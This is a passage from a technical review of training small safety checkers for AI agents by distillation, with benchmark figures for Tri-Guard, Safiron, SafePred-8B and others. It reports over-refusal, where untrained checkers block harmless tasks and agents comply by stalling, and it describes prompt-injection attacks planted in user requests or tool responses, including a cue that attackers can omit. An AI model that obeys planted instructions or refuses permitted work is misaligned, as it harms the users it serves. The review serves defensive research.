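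Dai and colleagues used a frozen copy of the agent's own base model as the teacher, rather than a stronger model, and made its job easier by giving it the harmful goal in a single statement. They trained a small add-on that feeds eight learned vectors into the agent's model before each action, and left the agent's parameters unchanged. The effect on the agent may therefore differ from that of ordinary fine-tuning, but a developer could apply the same filters to text from a frontier teacher.

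The base model wrote eight candidates for each of 55 file-system tasks, 440 in all. A format check kept a candidate only if it contained a well-formed FINISH action with a message and no other action. GPT-4.1-mini then judged the candidate using the task description and the refusal message. To pass, the candidate had to name a risk that applied to the task and clearly decline the harmful goal, without claiming to have completed the harmful action or proposing another one. The judge had a separate label for refusals that named the wrong risk. The researchers accepted a candidate only if the judge's confidence was at least 0.8.

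Removing duplicates and limiting each task to three targets left 52 targets from 28 tasks. The other 27 tasks produced nothing usable in eight attempts. At least 16 of those 28 tasks must have produced only one or two distinct targets. Lucky successes are most likely at such low pass rates, which makes the wrong-risk label valuable. If the base model refused to delete the backups, citing malware when the real danger was data loss, a decision-match filter would accept the refusal, but this judge should reject it.

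Dai and colleagues then paired the targets with 78 recorded states, each taken just before the agent answered the final request. They dropped two states in which the harm had already happened and others for which no target had survived. They also dropped five pairs because the base model had stopped safely without help. They kept one target per state, which left 36 safety examples from 21 of the original 55 tasks, and added 20 harmless examples.

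The judge reads a task description that states the goal outright, while the agent has to work out the goal from the conversation. The judge could therefore miss a candidate that names the right risk but supports it with something that never appeared in the conversation. The judge also accepts only refusals, so none of the 36 examples teaches the agent to find a safe way to finish a task, which is the purpose of "update".

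In a further test on Qwen3.5-9B, Dai and colleagues changed only the model that wrote the targets. Of 30 harmful test tasks, none succeeded with the base model's own targets, one with targets from the larger Qwen3.5-27B, four with those from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 11 with those from Kimi-K2.5. The researchers think the add-on can more easily steer a model toward text that resembles its own. A difference of one task is too small to separate the two Qwen models, and full fine-tuning might work better with an unfamiliar style. But the Kimi-K2.5 result suggests that a more capable teacher does not always produce more useful training text.

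### When the label is wrong

A decision-match filter treats every disagreement between the teacher and the label as the teacher's mistake. With a frontier teacher, the label may be wrong in most of these cases. If the teacher errs on 2 percent of states and the labels on 5 percent, and the errors are independent, the two will disagree on about 70 states in 1,000. The teacher will be right in about 70 percent of those.

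Resampling can make a labelling error worse, because it rejects the teacher's sound analyses until one matches the wrong label. For example, Tri-Guard's rules would label the backup deletion "proceed". If the teacher writes "proceed" one time in five and "update" otherwise, eight attempts give an 83 percent chance that at least one "proceed" analysis enters the training data. That analysis would explain why the agent may delete what could be the company's only backups.

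Other states have no single right answer. For example, an off-site listing might show a copy of the folder, but nobody has tested whether it can be restored. One careful reviewer might let the deletion run because the user asked to free up space, while another might ask for a test first. If the label records only one of these decisions, the filter removes every analysis that reaches the other. The remaining examples make the decision look clearer than it is, and the student gets little practice with doubtful cases.

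A developer could send disagreements for a second opinion instead of discarding them. *BARRED*, a method for training small models to enforce custom policies, has several models debate whether the label of a synthetic example is correct. Its ablation experiments indicate that the debate is important for label accuracy. At the error rates above, only about 70 states in 1,000 would need such a review, and the developer could correct the label whenever the review supported the teacher's analysis.

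### Planting the risk in advance

Another way to get reliable labels is to create the danger deliberately. Huang, Hua and colleagues did this for Safiron, an 8-billion-parameter checker, in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data* (2025). Safiron reads an agent's complete plan before any of it runs, classifies it as harmless or risky, and gives a risk category and a short explanation.

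To make the training data, the model Mixtral-8x22B first writes a harmless plan and then changes it to include a risk from one of eight categories, such as a privacy violation or financial loss. It may alter one action, replace several, lead the plan to a different ending, or add a harmful detour that returns to the original last step. As with StepGuard, the label is known in advance, but here it applies to the whole plan. Zheng and colleagues note that the data has no labels for individual steps.

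The results show that the labels depend little on the teacher's own judgment. Mixtral correctly classified 40.9 percent of the 1,672 plans in the researchers' benchmark. It classified almost all of them as risky, and doing so for every plan would score 40.1 percent. Safiron, trained on data Mixtral generated, scored 94.9 percent.

Part of this success could come from Safiron recognising traces of the planting process, since the researchers built the benchmark in a similar way. They therefore also tested it on 200 plans from two multi-agent systems, half of which human experts had edited to be harmful. Accuracy was still above 90 percent when a module converted the plans to a standard format.

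A planted risk gives a correct label only if the altered plan is really dangerous and still makes sense. Huang and colleagues trained a reward model, which scores examples for quality, to check this. It gives each example a score from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

- whether the planted actions fit the sequence
- whether the next original action can still run
- whether an attacker would gain more than the attack costs
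- whether the explanation makes clear why the risk arises
- whether the category is the best match

DeepSeek-R1 supplied the training scores. Across three groups of human ratings, its scores on the five criteria correlated with the humans' scores at between 0.46 and 0.88.

The third criterion suits attacks better than accidents. An agent that deletes the only backups to free space benefits no attacker, so the example could get a low score even though it is realistic. A strict cut-off could therefore remove examples of honest mistakes, which Tri-Guard's data also lack.

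The researchers compared several ways of using the scores, each time training Safiron on 4,000 examples:

| Filter | Verdict correct | Risky plans detected | Category correct | Explanation correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (baseline) | 93.9% | 91.8% | 55.6% | 48.8% |
| Average score above 1.5 | 94.7% | 92.0% | 56.8% | 49.5% |
| Average score above 2 | 94.8% | 91.6% | 54.9% | 48.4% |
| Every score above 2 | 94.8% | 90.6% | 54.1% | 48.2% |
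| Trained classifier | 95.1% | 91.5% | 60.2% | 53.7% |

The simple cut-offs made almost no difference to categories and explanations, and most of the small changes are within the variation between training runs. Huang and colleagues suspect that the cut-offs discard many useful examples. The last filter did better. It is a small classifier trained on about 1,400 keep-or-discard decisions to combine the five scores. However, those decisions came from building the test benchmark, so some of the gain may have come from making the training data more like the test.

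The table also shows that a model can correctly judge a plan risky but misidentify the risk. Safiron named the planted category in only 64.6 percent of the risky plans it detected, even after further training with reinforcement learning, which gave half credit for a correct "risky" verdict with the wrong category. GPT-5 detected 99 percent of the risky plans but named the right category in 35.5 percent of those.

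These figures suggest that a decision-match filter would keep GPT-5's analyses of roughly 664 of the 671 risky plans in the same benchmark, but only about 46 of the 1,001 harmless ones, because GPT-5 flagged nearly all of those as well. About 93 percent of the remaining examples would be risky, and nearly two-thirds of these would pass the filter despite naming a category other than the planted one. The categories overlap, so a different category does not always mean bad reasoning.

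The change in the mix of harmless and risky examples could matter as much as the wrong reasons. When Huang and colleagues went from three harmless examples per risky one to four risky examples per harmless one, detection of risky plans rose by 15 to 20 points. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 10,000 examples often added only 2 to 5 points. A filter that removes mostly harmless cases can therefore shift the student's threshold for flagging a plan as risky, even if every decision it keeps is correct.

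Their benchmark may also make the loss of ambiguous cases hard to detect. Three reviewers examined each pair of harmless and risky plans, and the benchmark includes only the pairs all three approved. This gives clean labels, but a student model that handles ambiguous cases badly would lose few points.

### Testing whether the analysis supports its decision

The next step is to test whether the reasons support the decision. Most work on this concerns questions with known answers, not agents. Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, used a judge model to check a student's reasoning for faithfulness, meaning that it supports the answer the student gave, and soundness, meaning that it supports the correct answer. They used these tests on the trained student, but a developer could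 use them on the teacher's text before training.

Xie and colleagues also weighted each training example based on the student's loss on the reasoning, $L_r$, and on the answer, $L_a$. The weight falls as $L_r + L_a + |L_r - L_a|$ rises. This expression equals twice the larger loss, so an example counts for less if the student finds either part hard to predict. On five reasoning benchmarks, the weighting raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter student from 44.3 to 49.4 percent. For risk analyses, this could be a problem because stock phrases about the dangers of deletion are easy to predict and would keep a high weight.

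For questions about a set of documents, *Beyond the Answer* (2026) uses a more direct test. It passes the candidate reasoning to a separate reader prompt to check whether it leads to the answer. For a risk analysis, a developer could delete the decision, give the rest to another model, and ask which decision follows. *HEAL* (2026), which deals with mathematics, has a judge grade the whole solution as valid, valid with minor gaps, or invalid. A solution can be graded invalid even if its final answer is correct.

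These tests detect different faults. Suppose a person has labelled the backup deletion "update", and the agent has not yet looked at the off-site storage. The table shows what each test should do with four flawed analyses:

| Teacher's analysis | Decision match | Reader without the trajectory | Judge with the trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A tool response contains a planted order to delete the folder. Update." (There is no such order.) | Keeps | Keeps | Rejects |
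| "The off-site listing shows no other copy. Update." (The agent never listed it.) | Keeps | Keeps | Rejects |
| "The history shows no other copy, so the loss may be permanent. Proceed." | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| "Deleting files can be dangerous. Update." | Keeps | Probably keeps | Rejects only if it requires specific evidence |

The reader adds little in these four cases because an invented fact can support a decision as well as a real one. It would be more useful for catching an analysis whose decision matches the label but contradicts the reasons given for it. To catch invented facts, the judge needs the full trajectory and an instruction to check each claim against it.

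Such a judge is likely to be least reliable on hard cases with wrong conclusions, where its accuracy matters most. *CausalOPD* (2026) checks each step of a model's reasoning against written criteria in three fields, including medicine and law. Its verdicts agreed with reference chains of reasoning in 97.7 to 99.2 percent of cases. On the hardest cases with a wrong conclusion, agreement fell to between 85.8 and 91.0 percent.

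A judge can also share the teacher's mistaken assumptions. *RAudit* (2026) tested audits in which the auditor is not given the right answer, and found that they can detect a conclusion that does not follow from the reasoning but cannot correct consistently biased reasoning. Such an audit might pass "The folder is named old, old backups are redundant, so proceed" because the reasoning is coherent. In the same experiments, weaker judges missed cases of sycophancy (a model giving in to what the user seems to want) that stronger judges caught, which is a reason for caution about using a small, cheap model as the only judge.

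### Measuring what the filters keep

The only way to know how many bad analyses remain after filtering is to read some of them. The student's accuracy is a poor substitute for this check, because *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found that a student model in medicine could give better answers while its written reasoning became less reliable.

*RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long real-world conversations, offers an example of a serious audit. A model that had not helped build the dataset graded the labels and the reasoning separately, and their failure rates differed widely. The model flagged significant questions about 443 of 1,533 entries (29 percent). When people checked the flagged entries against the source, they confirmed a defect in between half and three-quarters of them, depending on the group.

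The auditor's first prompt described some of the reference answers wrongly and gave no guidance on one type of entry. Fixing the prompt removed 305 serious complaints that concerned only the reasoning. Discarding every example flagged under the first prompt would have thrown away many good ones.

A similar audit of risk analyses can be small. If reviewers read 200 randomly chosen analyses alongside their trajectories and found 22 unsound, the developer could estimate that 11 percent of the full set is unsound, give or take about four percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish the two cases in the earlier example, where the same filter left either 11 or 18 percent of the data unsound.

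## Fine-tuning the small model and what it gains

The analyses that pass the filters become the targets for fine-tuning. This stage takes little work compared with collecting and checking the text. Chen and colleagues trained SafePred-8B in 36 GPU-hours, with five passes through 1,417 examples. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves Qwen3-8B's original parameters unchanged. Sun and colleagues made Tri-Guard from Qwen3.5-9B and modified the standard loss so that some of the teacher's analyses count more than others.

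### The weighted loss

In Tri-Guard's training, each example $i$ has an input $x_i$, a target text $y_i$ of $N_i$ tokens and a weight $w_i$. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{\sum_i w_i \sum_{n=1}^{N_i} -\log P_\theta\left(y_{i,n} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,n-1}\right)}{\sum_i w_i N_i}$$

As before, only the analysis and the decision contribute to the loss. The weight applies equally to every token of an example, so if one analysis has a weight of 1.5 and another 0.5, each token of the first counts three times as much as each token of the second. The weights therefore don't make the decision count more relative to the wording of the analysis, and the decision is still only a few tokens out of a hundred or more.

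The weight depends on how probable the teacher, GPT-5.4, found its own text:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{N_i} \sum_{n=1}^{N_i} \log P_T\left(y_{i,n} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,n-1}\right)$$

$P_T$ is the teacher's probability for each token it wrote. Using these probabilities requires much less information than comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities for every possible token. The researchers rescale $c_i$ to a weight between a lower and an upper bound, so that low-confidence analyses still contribute. Elsewhere, they describe the score as the average token probability, without the logarithm, over the analysis but not the decision. The two scores would rank some examples differently, but they have the same weakness.

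The weakness is that the score measures how predictable the text is, and predictable text can be wrong. Suppose the teacher analyses the deletion of `backups_old` in 150 tokens and gave each of them a probability of 0.9. The score is then −0.105. Now suppose the analysis contains "the history shows no other copy" when the history does list one, and the teacher gave the word "no" a probability of only 0.2. The correct decision depends on that word, but it is one token in 150, so the score falls only to −0.115. Once "no" is in the text, the words that follow are predictable, including a confident "update".

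A careful analysis can score worse than a stock warning about deletion. If it cites a particular observation, a date and a file path, the teacher could have phrased these details in many ways, so each of their tokens is less predictable. With 20 such tokens at a probability of 0.3 and the other 130 at 0.9, the score is −0.252. The loss would then give more weight to the stock warning than to the careful analysis. The score also wouldn't reveal a mistake that the teacher makes consistently, since the teacher would assign it a high probability each time.

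Confidence may still help identify analyses in which the teacher was uncertain throughout. Sun and colleagues don't compare Tri-Guard with a student trained without the weights, so nobody knows whether weighting helps. A developer who already samples several analyses per state could base the weight on how often their decisions agree, which at least reflects the decision rather than the phrasing.

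### Tri-Guard and its untrained base

Sun and colleagues tested Tri-Guard on Agent Security Bench, which has 51 legitimate tasks and 40 attacker instructions. Pairing each task with each instruction gives 2,040 cases. The attacker's instruction appears either in the user's request or in a tool's response, and the researchers used two wordings in each setting. An attack counts as successful if the agent selects the attacker's tool at any step, even if it later changes course. A task counts as successful only if the agent completes all of it, which usually takes two tools in the right order.

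The most informative comparison is with the untrained Qwen3.5-9B, doing the same job and choosing from the same three decisions. The table averages results over four agents, built on Qwen3-32B, Kimi-K2.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5.1.

| Checker | Attack success, request | Task success, request | Attack success, tool response | Task success, tool response |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 79.9% | 15.4% | 69.0% | 41.5% |
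| Untrained Qwen3.5-9B | 5.6% | 26.3% | 5.4% | 26.5% |
| Tri-Guard | 13.0% | 64.5% | 7.8% | 72.7% |

Training made Tri-Guard better at letting the user's task continue, but slightly worse at stopping attacks. The untrained model already stopped nearly all of them, so Tri-Guard's large safety gain over no checker did not come from training. When the planted text was in a tool's response, however, the untrained model blocked so much that agents finished fewer tasks than with no checker.

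Sun and colleagues attribute the change to Tri-Guard's decisions. On plans contaminated by an attack, the untrained model tends to choose "refuse", while Tri-Guard more often chooses "update" and still lets harmless plans proceed. Agents used the advice well, with 93 percent of cases settled by the next check after an "update" and only 2.5 percent reaching the limit on revisions. On the 51 tasks without an attack, agents did nearly as well under Tri-Guard's supervision as alone.

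The trade-off between completed tasks and successful attacks depends on where the attack text is planted. When it was in the user's request, the agent completed about five more tasks for each additional successful attack. When it was in tool responses, the agent completed about 19 more. Five might be acceptable if the worst outcome of an attack is an unwanted calendar entry, but not if the agent can transfer money.

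The attacks used two wordings, one of which adds a false statement that the user's task is already complete. Most of the extra successful attacks came from the wording without this statement. When the planted text was in the request, attacks under Tri-Guard succeeded in 6.5 percent of cases with the statement and 19.6 percent without it. In tool responses, the wording made almost no difference. This may be because a checker reading a request has to work out where the user's own wishes end, and the false statement happens to mark that point. If so, Tri-Guard relies partly on a cue that an attacker can leave out.

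The benefit also varied by agent. GPT-5.1 resisted many of the attacks without a checker. When tool responses contained planted text, adding Tri-Guard raised its task success only from 70.4 to 72.8 percent, but attack success fell from 27.4 to 11.4 percent. Agents that were easier to mislead gained much more. For example, Qwen3-32B's task success rose from 1.6 to 61.6 percent.

On this benchmark, the same case can count as both a refusal and a completed task. With Gemini-2.5-Pro as the agent and Tri-Guard as the checker, the agent completed the task in 81 percent of cases and refused in 39 percent, so at least 20 percent of cases counted as both. In those cases the agent probably declined the planted instruction in words and then finished the user's task, which is what it should do.

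Sun and colleagues also tested Tri-Guard on AgentHarm, scoring agents by the harmonic mean of their performance on harmless tasks and one minus their performance on harmful ones. This score is low if either part is low, so an agent that refuses everything scores badly. The average score was 62.4 without a checker, 73.5 with the untrained model and 80.9 with Tri-Guard. Performance on harmful tasks was slightly higher with Tri-Guard than with the untrained model (13.1 versus 9.9 percent), so the improvement from training again came from interrupting less harmless work. GPT-5.1 scored 80.3 without a checker and 79.7 with Tri-Guard, which suggests that an agent that already handles harmful requests well may gain nothing from Tri-Guard on this benchmark.

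Tri-Guard's training tasks came from different benchmarks than its test tasks, and the researchers found no passages of ten or more words shared between the two sets, which rules out copied test cases. The test attacks are still similar in kind to the training data, since both consist largely of planted instructions and harmful requests.

### SafePred-8B and its larger rivals

The results for SafePred-8B are much weaker. Chen and colleagues tested it with a GPT-4o agent on 100 OS-Harm tasks. A language model judged whether the agent complied with the safety policies and whether it completed the task. The last column of the table gives the share of tasks in which it did both. The figures for the untuned Qwen3-8B are based on the order in which Chen and colleagues list the models.

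| Safeguard | Policy compliance | Task success | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 87% | 22% | 22% |
| General safety prompt, no checker | 95% | 16% | 15% |
| Untuned Qwen3-8B as checker | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| SafePred-8B as checker | 94% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen3-Max as checker | 99% | 35% | 34% |

Training raised compliance by two tasks in 100, which could easily be chance. The untuned model already provided most of the improvement over having no checker. Chen and colleagues describe SafePred-8B's safety as comparable to that of DeepSeek-V3.2 in one passage and of Qwen3-Max in another. The second comparison is generous, because the agent broke a policy on six tasks with SafePred-8B and on one with Qwen3-Max.

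An agent can also easily comply with the rules by stalling instead of doing anything useful. A general safety prompt, with no second model, gave slightly higher compliance than SafePred-8B, but the agent completed fewer tasks. On the combined measure, SafePred-8B scored one task higher than no safeguard.

The large models improved the agent's work. Qwen3-Max raised task success to 35 percent, and another large model reached 38 percent with 98 percent compliance. The student learned from models like these but gave the agent almost none of that improvement. Its training examples came from the same benchmark as the test, which should have helped it, so its results on new desktop tasks could be even lower.

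One possible reason is that a checker can only improve task success by giving the agent good advice. The student can flag a risky click by recognising a pattern, but to suggest a better click it has to understand the state of the desktop and what the task still requires. Qwen3-Max already had that ability, and 1,417 examples may be too few to teach it to a model with 8 billion parameters.

Tri-Guard had an easier problem. Its base model already spotted most attacks and mainly erred by choosing "refuse" when it should have chosen "update". After an "update", the agent usually only had to ignore the planted text and return to a task of about two tool calls. The desktop tasks were much harder, and the GPT-4o agent failed 78 percent of them without any safeguard. Distillation seems to work best when the student already has most of the necessary ability but applies it badly.

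### What the analysis adds to the label

A student trained on written analyses also learns the decisions at the end of them, and the decisions alone may account for much of the improvement. A developer could test this by training a second student on the same states with only the decision as its target. Sun and colleagues compare Tri-Guard with its untrained base and with existing guard models, and Chen and colleagues compare SafePred-8B with its base and with larger models. Neither comparison includes a student trained on decisions alone.

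The closest test comes from chat moderation, where a model judges a single exchange and has no tools. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same dataset of harmful and harmless exchanges. One copy learned to give only the label. Others learned to write reasoning first, using DeepSeek-R1's reasoning at different lengths. A "mixed" copy was trained on half the examples with reasoning and half without, each marked with the type of answer wanted.

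The scores are F1 scores for detecting harm. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful exchanges that the model flags). The custom policies are rules the student had not seen in training.

| Training text | Standard tests | Custom policies |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (untrained model) | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| Labels only | 0.832 | 0.845 |
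| Full reasoning, about 15 sentences | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| One sentence of reasoning | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Mixed, answering without reasoning | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Mixed, answering with reasoning | 0.846 | 0.868 |

On the standard tests, training on labels alone produced 87 percent of the gain from training on full reasoning. The remaining difference was 0.009, while repeated runs of the same model typically vary by up to 0.005. Reasoning mattered more on the custom policies, where labels alone produced 63 percent of the gain. Nearly all of the advantage from reasoning on these policies came from one test, CoSA, in which the usual assumptions about harm don't hold. For example, a game studio may permit slurs that a general moderation policy forbids. The student trained only on labels scored 0.818 on CoSA, and the student trained on full reasoning scored 0.882.

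That pattern makes sense. If the rules stay the same, a model can learn which inputs go with which label. If a new rule contradicts what the model learned, it has to read and apply the rule, and writing out the steps gives it a chance to do so. For an agent, the new rule might be a company policy that lets it delete backups older than seven years. A label-only checker that has learned to block such deletions might keep blocking them, while a checker that first writes down what the policy permits would be more likely to allow them.

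The mixed student beat the label-only student even when both answered without reasoning. So at least some of the benefit seems to come from training on the reasoning, whether or not the student writes out its own reasoning when answering. A developer could train a checker this way and ask for the analysis only when it is needed, to save time. Sreedhar and colleagues found that full reasoning increased running time by 171 percent, and one sentence of reasoning increased it by 35 percent.

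DeepSeek-R1 was given the correct label before it wrote its reasoning. This answer-conditioned generation did a lot of damage in mathematics, but here the students still did slightly better with the reasoning than with labels alone. The researchers removed reasoning that openly mentioned the label, but they did not train a student on reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote without the answers, which might have helped more. The result suggests that answer-conditioned text is less harmful when the task is to choose between a few categories.

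Sreedhar and colleagues also found that training on 5,000 examples with reasoning worked as well as training on the full dataset. They present this as an advantage of reasoning, but their main comparison has no student trained on 5,000 examples with labels only, so training on labels alone might need just as few.

#### Labels for agents' actions

For agents, there is good evidence that labels alone can teach a small model a lot. In *WebGuard*, by Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), a separate group from the one behind StepGuard, trained annotators explored 193 websites and rated 4,939 actions by their consequences. They used "safe" for actions with trivial effects, such as following a link, "low" for small, reversible changes, such as adding an item to a cart, and "high" for significant or irreversible ones, such as sending an email or deleting an account. The annotators recorded no reasons,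 so the researchers trained their models to output only the rating.

WebGuard fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,982 examples, raising its accuracy at rating the risk of test actions from under 40 percent to 80 percent. The share of high-risk actions it identified rose from about 20 percent to 76 percent. GPT-4o without fine-tuning reached 57.5 percent accuracy. No teacher model wrote any of the training text. The gain is larger than any SafePred-8B showed, but the two evaluations measured different things. WebGuard tested ratings of single actions, not whether an agent that uses the fine-tuned model to check its actions completes its tasks.

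The trained model rated a click on a "Checkout" button as high risk, though the click did not necessarily place an order. It also rated steps in the middle of a passport application as high risk, though nothing irreversible happens until someone submits the form. In both cases it seems to have judged the action by its label or setting. A student that had to write what an action would change before rating its risk might have avoided these mistakes, if it could predict the change correctly.

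More reasoning can also make a checker miss more high-risk actions. When Zheng and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet screenshots, its extended thinking mode improved overall accuracy on all four test sets, but the model found fewer of the high-risk actions on three of them and no more on the fourth. Sun and colleagues found that reasoning mode instead made Qwen3.5-9B more cautious. The effect of reasoning on a checker's strictness therefore depends on the model, and a developer has to measure it.

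*SeerGuard*, a safeguard for phone agents, trains one model both to predict the next screen and to assess the risk. On an 8-billion-parameter model, it raised a combined score for safety and usefulness from 0.191 to 0.596. That gain is for the whole framework, which also screens the user's instruction, so it doesn't separate the effect of the predictions from the effect of the risk labels.

#### The analysis as advice

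A second reason to have a checker write an analysis is that the agent reads it. When Chen and colleagues removed the risk guidance from their full system, which runs on a large model, the agent complied with the policies on all 44 long-term-risk tasks but completed only seven, compared with ten when it had no safeguard. A difference of three tasks is small, but the direction is plausible, because an agent that learns only that its action was unacceptable may not know what to do instead.

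A proper test for Tri-Guard would have to separate these two uses. Sun and colleagues could train four students on the same states:

- one that writes only the decision, after which the agent receives a fixed hint to try something safer
- one that writes only the decision, after which an untrained model writes the advice
- one that writes the decision first and the analysis second
- one that writes the analysis first, as Tri-Guard does

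If the third did as well as the fourth, the analysis would be useful as advice but would not improve the decision. If the second also did as well, there would be little reason to pay for thousands of frontier-model analyses, since labels and a prompted small model would be enough. The first would show how much a bare warning helps. This experiment would need no new data, because each target is a part or a rearrangement of the existing ones.

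### Students that act and students that rewrite thoughts

When the student is the agent itself, its training text is usually quite different. *ToolSafety* (Xie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 14,290 examples in which a tool-using model should refuse. In 5,668 of them, the user asks for something harmful. In the others, the request is harmless but a tool returns harmful content, either after one call or at the end of a series. For example, a user asks for the text in an image, and the text turns out to be hateful.

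GPT-4o wrote nearly everything in the examples, playing the user, the tools and the agent, and it also checked the finished results. The researchers read 200 of the accepted examples and found them all valid. This is distillation from a stronger model, but the targets are refusals with a short explanation, not risk analyses. None of the examples require the student to predict what an action will do. Training on them would therefore not teach the student to hesitate in the backup example, where no one has asked for anything harmful and the folder listing contains nothing offensive.

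The training worked well within its scope. Before it, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B refused about three-quarters of harmful requests that involved a single tool call and almost none that involved several. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned both models on the refusals together with 200,000 examples of ordinary tool use. When harmful content appeared after two to five steps, the trained Qwen model refused 93 to 100 percent of the time and the Llama model 71 to 90 percent. Both remained about as capable on harmless tasks as before. Attacks designed to get around refusals still lowered the Llama model's refusal rate on AgentHarm from 76 to 66 percent.

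The large amount of ordinary data mattered. With 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals, the student declined 14.8 percent of harmless tasks. With ten times as many of each, it declined 2.3 percent. The ratio of ordinary examples to refusals was the same, so the student apparently needed more practice with tools before it could tell when a refusal was appropriate.

Rewriters, such as Zhang and colleagues' MirrorGuard and the one from *AgentBoundary*, are closer to this report's subject because they are trained to produce reasoning about an action. A prompted instructor module wrote the reasoning used to train MirrorGuard.

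MirrorGuard reduced the unsafe rate of UI-TARS, a computer-use agent from ByteDance, from 66.5 to 13.0 percent. GuardAgent, the best competing safeguard, only reduced it to 53.9 percent. On average across the tests, the agent refused 5.1 percent of harmless tasks with MirrorGuard, compared with 22.2 percent with conventional monitoring. These results compare MirrorGuard with an unprotected agent and with other safeguards. As the Tri-Guard results show, a model can look much safer than an unprotected agent when much of its safety was there before training. The more relevant comparison would be with the same 7-billion-parameter model prompted to correct unsafe thoughts, without fine-tuning.

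A rewriter is also harder to compare with a label-only student, because it produces only text and no label. The nearest equivalent would be a student that only decides whether a thought needs correcting, with a fixed sentence such as "check what this will affect before acting" added whenever it does. If that worked nearly as well as rewriting, most of MirrorGuard's benefit would come from identifying which thoughts need correcting.

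### Matching the teacher to the student

There is little evidence that the strongest teacher produces the best student, although developers usually choose the strongest one they can afford. Some evidence suggests that it doesn't. In the distributed-risk experiments described earlier, targets from the agent's own base model worked far better than those from Kimi-K2.5, though that method may be unusually sensitive to an unfamiliar style. Safiron also became very accurate on data from a teacher with poor judgment, because its labels came from the risks planted in the data, not from the teacher's judgment.

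The gains from fine-tuning also depend on the student model. In *ToolSafety*, two models of similar size learned from the same text, but one became much safer in long trajectories than the other. Xie and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from pretraining. SafePred-8B shows another limit, since it reproduced the output format of its large teacher models but not their effect on the agent's work.

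The style of a strong teacher's text can be a poor fit for a small student. If the student assigns a very low probability to the phrasing, training may change the student a good deal before any of its decisions improve. The text may also leave out steps that a small model needs, such as searching for another copy of the backups. Rephrasing the analysis in simpler words would help with the style but would not restore the missing steps.

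Before training, a developer can check with little compute how familiar each teacher's style is to the student, by computing the average log-likelihood that the student assigns to that teacher's analyses. This is the same calculation as Tri-Guard's confidence score, but with the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. A very low value suggests that the style is unfamiliar, but a high value is not enough to recommend a teacher, because stock warnings are also easy to predict.

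Small trial runs would be more informative. A developer could have three teachers analyse the same few thousand states, train one student on each set of analyses, and compare the students' decisions on states that no student has seen. A trial with only a few hundred analyses could fail to show a good teacher's benefit. When Sreedhar and colleagues trained students for the same number of passes, those given 500 examples averaged 0.746 on the standard tests, below the untrained model's 0.774, while those given 2,500 averaged 0.828, close to the result for the full dataset.

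## Teaching from the small model's own attempts

In supervised fine-tuning, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. When it later works alone, it continues from its own text, which sometimes contains mistakes. Suppose a student is analysing the deletion of `backups_old` and writes early on that the off-site storage holds a second copy, although the agent never looked there. The teacher's analyses rarely contain such a mistake, so they rarely show how to notice and correct one. The student will probably rely on its false statement and conclude "proceed".

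The problem is larger for a student that acts, because its mistakes also change the situation it faces next. If it deletes the wrong folder at step 3, step 4 starts from a state that no teacher trajectory contained. The problem is smaller for a checker, because another model writes the trajectory it reads. But after an "update", Tri-Guard has to judge a plan shaped by its own advice, while the agents in its training data ran without it.

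### How small errors grow

This mismatch held back an early version of the agent in *Thought Cloning*, which moved through a simple grid world of rooms, keys and locked doors. The agent learned from a million demonstrations by a hand-coded solver, whose plans the researchers translated into English thoughts. During training, the part of the agent that chose actions always received the solver's perfect thoughts. In tests it received the agent's own thoughts, and the agent often failed, switching back and forth between wrong plans without trying anything new. It had never practised recovering from a wrong thought. When the researchers switched abruptly to the agent's own thoughts during training, the agent produced too much nonsense. Gradually lowering the share of perfect thoughts from 100 percent to zero solved the problem.

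A classical result on learning by imitation shows how fast such errors can grow, and Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, apply it to language-model agents. Suppose a task has $H$ steps, and in the states the teacher would reach, the student departs from the teacher's choice with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The chance that it has gone wrong before step $t$ is then at most $(t-1)\varepsilon$. In the worst case it does everything wrong from there on, so the expected number of extra mistakes is at most

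$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} (t-1)\,\varepsilon = \frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,\varepsilon$$

With 20 steps and an error rate of 2 percent, the bound is 3.8 mistakes. If the student has the same error rate in the states it reaches itself, the bound falls to $H\varepsilon$, or 0.4 mistakes. Training on the student's own attempts is meant to bring its error rate in those states down to that level.

Both figures are upper limits, not predictions. The second holds only if a student that copies the teacher's choice in a bad state does no worse than the teacher does in its own, better states. This requires the teacher to be able to recover from the student's mistakes.

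### Scoring the student's text

On-policy distillation trains the student on text that it writes itself. At each token, the loss compares the teacher's probabilities for what should come next with the student's:

$$L_{\text{on}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_{n=1}^{N} D\big(P_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n}) \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\big)$$

Here $y_{<n}$ is the student's text up to token $n$, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

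$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

which adds up over all possible next tokens $v$ and is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Some methods swap $P$ and $Q$.

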